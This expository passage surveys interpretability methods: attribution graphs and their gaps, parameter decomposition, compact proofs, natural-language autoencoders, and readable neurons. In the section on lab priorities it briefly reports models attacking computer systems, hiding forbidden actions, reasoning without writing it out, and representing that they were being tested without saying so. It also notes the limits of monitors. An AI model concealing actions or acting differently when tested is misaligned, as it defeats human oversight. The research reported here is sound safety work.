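Cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 27 reduces completeness by a third, and 27 is still far more than the four to seven items people can hold in mind. The researchers therefore group the nodes. For example, in a prompt about the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the three into one supernode. For another question it might be better to keep them separate. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

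The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram accounts for, because the diagram leaves out necessary but dull parts, such as features marking a prompt as mathematical. The completeness scores therefore apply to the pruned graph, not the diagram most readers see.

Names also leave out information. One of the "Texas" features responds to texts about law and government in Texas. This doesn't matter for the question about Dallas, but it might for another prompt, and someone who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect it. CIGOL's relation "adjacent" had a similar problem. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and names before running the tests, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

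*ADAG* (2026) describes a program that automates the grouping and naming, and tests it on questions about state capitals. By then, another group had found a very similar two-step circuit in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The program sorts the parts of the graph into 64 groups, and a language model describes what activates each group and what the group promotes. One group is labelled "Dallas Texas", so the boundary between the two steps may depend partly on how the parts are grouped. In a comparison with human descriptions, the language model's score was for the best of its 20 attempts, so automatic naming looks more reliable than it would with a single attempt.

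### What the graphs leave out

By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They write that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only weak evidence that the model has none.

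One large gap in the method is that it does not explain where attention goes. Because it keeps attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model retrieved it from there. In the acronym prompt, the word "National" appears to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes. For many prompts, this is what needs explaining. Anthropic's researchers later extended the method to cover some of it.

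Error nodes are another gap. They have no incoming connections, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop when she reaches one.

The replacement can also reach the right output by a different route from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer method with training a separate transcoder for each layer. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step path through successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in turn. If the original model does this, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

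Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in both the replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

A graph can also be right in outline but fail to predict a detail. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum on one path and works out its last digit on another. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. A person who knew the circuit could predict that the last digit would change, but not always the new digit.

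### Dividing the weights themselves

An attribution graph explains one prompt through a substitute network. Parameter decomposition instead divides the original network's own weights into parts that should apply to every prompt. Braun and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, set three aims:

- faithfulness, meaning that the parts add up to the original weights;
- minimality, meaning that as few parts as possible are needed for any one input;
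- simplicity, meaning that each part involves as little machinery as possible.

"Faithfulness" here means only that the parts add up to the right weights, which is narrower than its meaning in "faithful explanation". Parts can meet this condition and still divide the weights in a way unrelated to how the network works. A list of every individual neuron would also be perfectly accurate, but Braun and colleagues reject it as far too long.

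These aims can conflict. For example, a small network might have four inputs and four outputs. The first two inputs each feed the first two outputs with weight 1, and the last two inputs each feed the last two outputs with weight 2. The table compares three ways to divide these eight weights into parts when only the first two inputs are in use. Complexity is measured by rank. A part has rank 1 if every row in its grid of weights is a multiple of the same row.

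| Division | Parts in all | Parts needed | Rank of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two blocks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight separate | 8 | 4 | 1 |

All three divisions add up to the original network, but only the two blocks do well on both minimality and simplicity. Keeping the whole network as a single part satisfies only minimality, and splitting it into separate weights satisfies only simplicity. Real networks may have no division that does well on both. If a mechanism needs several ranks, favouring simplicity more strongly breaks it into pieces, so more pieces are needed at once.

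Braun and colleagues start with a set of candidate parts and train them. For each input, they estimate which parts matter most to the output, run the network with only those, and adjust the parts to bring the result closer to the original output. The training also keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights and penalises complexity. They tested the method on three toy networks whose correct parts they already knew, and it recovered those parts with small errors. One of these networks spread its calculations over several layers, so dividing it by layer could not have captured them.

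Removing parts that seem unneeded can give a misleading result if their effects cancel out. Suppose two such parts contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the output by 5. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that removes a random fraction of each part that seems unneeded. In this example, random fractions between none and all would shift the output by about 1.7 on average, which is a fairly weak training signal that something is wrong.

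*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the most damaging combination, which here means removing one part and keeping the other. Its parts must pass this test on each input, so calling a part unnecessary is a much stronger claim under this method.

Researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the parts have recognisable functions. For example, two parts in an attention layer together detect "it" with a verb such as "is". Others help close brackets or choose between "his" and "her". Each attention layer contains several units called heads, and the parts often span more than one head, so a person examining each head separately would have missed them.

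Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. This is a harder test than naming a part, because a wrong account of the part would probably lead to the wrong change. They describe the edit as a proof of concept, and the model is tiny by current standards. A person still has to decide what each part is for, as Bratko did with Duce's concepts. Both methods favour short descriptions, which people won't necessarily recognise.

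### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Mathematical proof is a stricter way to judge an explanation. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers.

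Four numbers from 0 to 63 give $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is but, like building an endgame database, requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. In these networks, attention goes mostly to the largest number, which the network then copies to its output. A proof can check this behaviour on just the 4,096 pairs of numbers and bound how much everything else could interfere.

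The guarantee weakens at that limit. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and 64 small leftover effects can each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their signs are random, they will typically shift the lead by about 0.8, and the network will almost always be right. But without information about their pattern, a proof has to allow for all 64 lowering the lead at once, by a total of 6.4, so it can't guarantee the answer.

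Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the mechanism and guaranteed less accuracy, but more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. They identified the accumulation of leftover errors with no apparent structure as a main obstacle to larger proofs.

Bratko's strategy for king and rook against king involved a milder form of this trade-off. His proof by readable lemmas gave a limit only eight ply longer than the one from Niblett's exhaustive check of the same strategy, probably because people had designed the strategy to have clean stages. Training doesn't require a network to have such stages, so the parts an explanation leaves out can matter much more.

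### Giving up on a complete account, or not

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that this was no longer the team's main aim. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure.

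A complete account of a whole network had proved difficult, and Lindsey also cites urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to a particular act, and they can learn that without explaining the whole network.

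One newer tool turns activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it.

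These descriptions are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A sentence could be false and still help the second copy reconstruct the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

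The best argument for still seeking a complete account of a network is that tools that explain only part of it can't show that a mechanism is absent. A monitor may detect one hidden plan and miss another. To rule out a mechanism, researchers would have to know what every relevant part of the network does, or prove a limit on what the parts they don't understand can do.

Some evidence also suggests that networks are easier to take apart than they looked. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and cases like this persuaded many people that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata now mostly blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. In a preliminary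 check of the language model Qwen3-32B, each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 90 percent of these had one main function, 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one ignores, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. From these descriptions, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, in a test that mixed relevant passages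 with random text.

That accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages and the judge is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also raise about 5,000 false alarms. Tigges and colleagues got a stronger result by using the descriptions to simulate neurons they had switched off. At high activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

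If a network's neurons were readable, people could explain it without a substitute network, which would avoid the risk of explaining the substitute instead of the original. But readable neurons would not make the whole network readable. A person who spent one minute on each of a million neurons would need about eight working years to read their descriptions, and she would still have to learn how the neurons combine. AI agents can do much of that reading, but she then needs a much faster way to check their account.
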